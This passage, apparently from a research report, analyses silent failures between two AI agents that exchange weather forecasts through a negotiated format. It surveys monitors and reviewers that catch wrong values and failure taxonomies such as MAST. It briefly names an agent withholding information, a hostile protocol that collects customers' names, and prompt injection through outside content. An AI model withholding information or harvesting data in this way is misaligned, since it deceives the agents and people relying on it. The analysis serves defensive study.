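If the service ignores B, the left side equals twice N(A), and SilentGuard withholds the count. This cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% on seven open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% on three GPT-5.6 models. In tests on nine real services, with one filter name wrong in the documentation, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to only 21.3%. SilentGuard mostly avoids errors by not answering. When a quarter of tasks had a fault, it answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

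Alice could do something similar by requesting forecasts for London and Cairo on the same day. If the replies are identical, Bob's routine is probably ignoring the location. This test would miss a Fahrenheit error, so she would still need a range check.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a gentler method, which warns the agent and suggests recovery tools when a result breaks an expected rule. The method helped most when a fault blocked the task. In Dip and colleagues' tests, its rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulted runs, because a wrong count usually didn't break any rule.

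A second model can also review the work. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a stronger model watched the agent after an error, and code checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in the tools' results. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The review took an average of 6.4 calls per run, so using it on every message would cancel the savings from a routine. The code check would accept 52, because that number appears in Bob's reply.

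Reviewers judge answers better when they have evidence. An early version of this monitor asked a model whether the answer was made up, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. Dip and colleagues found the same weakness in a model that could block results. It left 70.8% of answers wrong when it saw only the reply, but 6.1% when it also saw the extra queries.

To save money, Alice could have a model review a random 1% of replies. Suppose the reviewer detects wrong values as often as Kraishan's agents did. If every reply is wrong, Alice can expect the first detection after about

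1 / (0.01 × 0.588) ≈ 170 replies

If only one reply in a thousand is wrong, that becomes 170,000. At Kraishan's false-alarm rate, 100 reviews of a sound format would also produce about 27 warnings, so Alice should watch for a jump in the warning rate rather than react to each warning. The estimate is optimistic for repeated errors, because a reviewer that accepts 11°C as plausible for London in September will probably do so every time.

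To detect that error, Alice can compare the forecasts with the temperatures weather stations later record. Any single forecast may be a few degrees off, but if Bob's figures are about four degrees below the recorded high week after week, he is probably sending something other than the high. This check needs no model calls, but the first customers will have received the wrong number before it detects the error.

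## How failure taxonomies classify these breakdowns

Suppose Alice finds that Bob's temperatures have been about four degrees too low for weeks. To fix this, she needs to know whether the two models read the document differently, one of the routines has a bug, or Bob's data changed. Several research groups have classified the failures of multi-agent systems, which might help her find the cause. But they studied agents that talk in ordinary language, and their categories only partly fit negotiated formats.

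### MAST and its 14 failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Expert annotators read more than 150 traces, which are logs of everything the agents in a system wrote and did during one task. The traces came from five systems, three of which simulate software teams with agents in roles such as planner and programmer. The annotators noted what went wrong in each trace and grouped their notes until new traces stopped producing new types of failure.

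Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to test the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the first five traces, kappa was 0.24. After they rewrote, merged and split some of the failure modes, it rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds, so it measures agreement among people who had helped write the definitions and had spent hours settling their disagreements. Developers using the list for the first time would probably agree less.

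OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the remaining traces. In a check against human labels, it found 77% of the failures people marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. That check seems to have used only five traces.

The latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven systems. *MAD*, the dataset's public page, lists eight benchmarks and five language models. The taxonomy's 14 failure modes fall into three groups.

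| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | disobeying the task specification; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | the six modes in the next table |
| Task verification | 24% | stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Inter-agent misalignment means that agents fail to coordinate with one another. It is not a statement about their values.

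| Mode | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | an agent restarts the dialogue for no good reason and loses context | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | an agent proceeds on an assumption when information is unclear or missing | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | an agent drifts away from the intended goal | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | an agent has information that another one needs and doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
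| Ignored input | an agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | an agent's actions contradict its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |

### Different versions and inconsistent labels

MAST's category names and figures changed as its dataset grew. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an early version with five systems and 150 tasks. The April 2025 version had just over 200 traces. Its first group was "specification issues", and its three groups accounted for 42%, 37% and 21% of failures. One abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* mentions more than 1,000 traces and still uses "specification issues", while the final conference abstract mentions more than 1,600 and uses "system design issues".

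The share of failures to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% in the April 2025 version to 6.8% in the latest one. The latest version's larger dataset has a different mix of traces, so the drop doesn't mean that agents learned to ask more questions.

Later papers add to the confusion. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites the April 2025 shares. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) includes in its system design category poor task routing and competition for resources, though neither is one of MAST's 14 modes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for its own agents that closely match MAST's published shares.

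*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes information withholding as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target. That description fits Alice and Bob's disagreement about "temperature" well, but it differs from MAST's definition. Adding up label counts from several papers could therefore combine different failures under the same label.

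### What separates failed debates from successful ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from debates. In a typical debate, three to seven agents answer a question independently, read each other's answers and explanations, and revise their own for up to five rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models and classified the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A debate could receive several labels.

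Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. A recovery failure means that the group doesn't find, repair or keep the better-supported answer after an error or a disagreement. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that still has the wrong answer after several rounds has almost by definition failed to recover.

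The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. It leaves out coding tasks, so the shares for failed debates differ slightly from the totals above.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
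| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |

About 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Successful groups made reasoning mistakes as often as failed ones but corrected more of them. Some of the difference may come from the labelling. The prompt for labelling failed debates was written on the assumption that they had failed, while the prompt for successful debates left out the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large differences.

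These results don't transfer well to message formats. Only 98 of the failed debates (3%) involved agents with different interpretations of the task or its terms, and the agents corrected this kind of error relatively easily because each read the others' explanations. Alice's routine, by contrast, receives the number 11 with no explanation and never reconsiders it. Pitre and colleagues also note that their data don't fully capture agents that interact mainly through files, tools or memory.

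### Classifying five format failures

Neither taxonomy was designed for negotiated formats. The matches below are a judgement based on the published definitions.

| Failure | Closest label in MAST | Closest label in the debate taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends the daily mean and Alice reads it as the high | failure to ask for clarification, or information withholding | interpretation mismatch between agents |
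| Alice's routine looks for `weather_condition` instead of `weatherCondition` | disobeying the task specification | output-format or instruction-following error |
| A reply gives the temperature twice, and two programs pick different values | none | none |
| Bob's supplier switches from the mean to the high | none, or information withholding if Bob knew | none, or poor information sharing if Bob knew |
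| Bob's weather protocol demands customers' names | several, depending on how the agent behaves | none that describes an attack |

The faulty parser best fits MAST's label "disobeying the task specification", because the routine contradicts the document. A better test might have caught the mistake, but MAST classifies a failure by its origin even when a later check misses it.

**The divergent reading** fits more than one failure mode, as an example in MAST shows. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent has login documentation that describes the username as the account's phone number, but it tries the email address anyway. After getting an error, it asks for the correct username without mentioning that it has to be a phone number. Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding, but add that the supervisor also failed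 to ask for clarification.

The login failure comes from a misunderstanding about what a field means, which makes it the closest case in MAST to a failure of a negotiated format. The right label for the weather protocol depends on whether Bob's model had seen that the database stores daily means. If it had, it withheld information. If it hadn't, neither model had that information to withhold, and the only remaining fault is that neither asked for clarification. An annotator can't tell from the agreed document which of these happened.

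The parser differential fits none of the failure modes. No agent disobeyed an instruction, because the weather protocol has no rule about repeated fields. "Interpretation mismatch" doesn't apply either, because it describes agents interpreting a task or a term, and here only the parsers interpreted the message.

**Version drift** fits no mode either if Bob's supplier made the change without telling him, because both agents did exactly what they had done the day before. If Bob knew about the change and stayed silent, "information withholding" would apply.

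**The hostile proposal** fits several modes if an annotator classifies it by symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for groups of agents, maps attacks to MAST by symptom and links prompt injection through outside content to five modes: disobeying the task, resetting the conversation, derailment, withholding information and ignoring other agents. But Alice's model could leak the customers' names without showing any of these symptoms.

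### Why the labels fit badly

Annotators use the taxonomies to label conversations, but routines run without one. After a month of forecasts between Alice and Bob, the log contains short JSON messages. An annotator can't check them for a mismatch between reasoning and action, because routines don't state any reasoning. The labels could apply to the negotiation, which is a conversation, but the annotator would see three polite messages that end in agreement.

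A trace also covers a single task, but version drift happens between tasks. To detect it, an annotator would need to compare a forecast from September with one from October and know the actual temperature on both days.

Researchers usually know the right answers to benchmark tasks, so they can pick out the traces that failed. Nobody has the right answers for Bob's forecasts, so a silent failure would never enter the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* makes a related point by treating silent failures as a separate class to add to MAST's total. But it describes MAST as a taxonomy of design-time failures, which is too narrow because about a third of MAST's failures are coordination problems that arise while the agents are running.

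Ownership also affects how useful the label "system design issue" is. It helps a developer who can change every agent, and one developer usually can in a system like ChatDev, which simulates a software company. It is less useful for Alice and Bob, because they have different owners and nobody designed the pair as a system.

MAST also assumes that no agent is hostile. Cemri and colleagues focused on whether agents complete their tasks correctly and left security, cost and efficiency for later work. If Bob collects customers' names while sending accurate forecasts, the task succeeds, so the data collection wouldn't count as a failure under MAST.

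Even ordinary conversations don't always fit MAST's categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* applied the taxonomy to three cases of agents forecasting probabilities. In one, the agents settled near the midpoint, and the closest failure mode was one the paper had already described incorrectly.

### A scheme based on who can act

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the interacting agents have, then identifies who can act on each risk. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The examples below apply the three tiers to a change in Bob's data.

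| Tier | Situation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one company runs both agents | the company can update both routines at once |
| Federated governance | Alice and Bob use a platform with agreed rules | the platform can require Bob to announce changes |
| Open environment | Alice found Bob through a public database of protocol documents | Alice can check the forecasts herself or stop using them |

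Two strangers using Agora would normally be in the open tier, because no central body governs their exchange. Two firms with a contract could use the same protocol document, but their contract would put them closer to federated governance. A failure would get the same MAST label in both cases, although the firms would also have a remedy under their contract.

This scheme also leaves out some failures of negotiated formats. Reid and colleagues concentrate on failures that arise between agents and treat single-agent failures as background, so a misspelt field in Alice's routine is mostly outside their subject. They also don't examine cases where an agent's human owner breaks the agreed rules, so it would seem to be out of scope if Bob's owner deliberately violated a platform's privacy policy.

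Their selection of risks reflects current evidence, but neither it nor Anbiaee and colleagues' lifecycle ratings of Agora is a count of failures. Both schemes are more useful for choosing precautions before Alice adopts a format than for diagnosing a wrong forecast afterwards.

### Does coordination matter more than format?

The taxonomies seem to support the view that coordination causes most failures and format causes few. In the debate study, 114 of the 3,211 failed debates (under 4%) involved an error in output format or instruction-following, while over 80% involved a consensus failure. Cemri and colleagues likewise attribute many failures to how developers organise agents, and they don't expect better models alone to be enough.

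Agents that exchange mostly free text have few chances to get a format wrong, but format errors can be more common when a system depends on a strict format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, which begins each task by having a model list a set number of agents in a required layout. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 22 to 57% of failures on three benchmarks. These figures are approximate, since one set adds up to 102%, and the researchers chose this case because it was an outlier. Current models make such errors less often, and it is easy to notice when a system produces no answer. Still, the result suggests that the share of failures caused by format errors depends heavily on what is being studied.

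MAST's coordination group is also broader than its name suggests. Its largest mode, reasoning–action mismatch, covers cases where a single agent's actions contradict its own reasoning. Without that mode, the group's share of failures falls from 32% to 19%. The group also includes the phone login failure, although naming the field `phone_number` instead of `username` might have prevented it. The size of each category thus depends partly on how the researchers defined it.

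Experiments are better evidence than each category's share of failures. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev and raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and user prompts. In another experiment, they added a check of the program against the overall goal, which raised the rate by 15.6 points. System design clearly mattered in both experiments, but neither changed a message format, so they can't show whether system design or message format matters more.

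The debate study gives the coordination view less support. Access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but adding agents, assigning roles or putting a supervisor in charge didn't significantly reduce failures overall.

Formats may also be part of the remedy for poor coordination. Cemri and colleagues include standardised communication protocols among their suggested remedies, although they say protocols are often insufficient to prevent inter-agent misalignment. For example, a precise definition of "temperature" wouldn't guarantee Alice and Bob useful rain warnings, but they can't coordinate on the forecast at all without one.

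### Whether a label helps fix the fault

Cemri and colleagues present MAST as a debugging tool. Counting the labels across many traces shows a developer which failures are most common, and counting again after a change shows whether it reduced those failures or created others. The results of their changes to ChatDev are encouraging, but they compared the system only before and after, and a developer who had never seen the taxonomy might have made the same improvements.

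A label can also lead a developer to the wrong fix. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can result from an agent withholding it, another agent ignoring it, or a model losing track of a long conversation. These causes look similar in a trace but need different fixes. If Alice labels the temperature problem "failure to ask for clarification", she might change her model's prompt, which would not affect a routine that is already running.

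Pitre and colleagues used their categories to predict errors one round before they began. Their predictions of early agreement were right in 66% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been right in 56%. The method relies on how agents' answers and stated confidence change between rounds. A routine has neither rounds nor stated confidence, so Alice couldn't use this method to monitor forecasts.

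A taxonomy organised by where the repair belongs would be more useful to her. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes one by Greyling, which sorts failures by the part of the software around the model that needs fixing. For a negotiated format, Alice could do something similar by keeping the raw messages, the document's hash and a copy of each version of her routine. When a forecast turns out to be wrong, she could check the following:

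1. **Her routine against the document.** If they contradict each other, the routine has a bug.
2. **The stored message in every program that reads it.** If the programs extract different values and the document permits both, she has found a parser differential.
3. **An old request, repeated by Bob on the same weather readings.** If the answer has changed, something on his side has drifted.
4. **A sample day with known readings.** If Bob's routine returns 11 and Alice expects 15, they read "temperature" differently.
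5. **The fields that the document requires.** If a weather service asks for customers' names, the proposal itself is suspect, even if all the forecasts are correct.

Alice can do the first, second and fifth checks herself. The third and fourth need Bob's cooperation, and a dishonest Bob could fake the results. She would then have to compare his forecasts with an outside source, which would show that they are wrong but not why.
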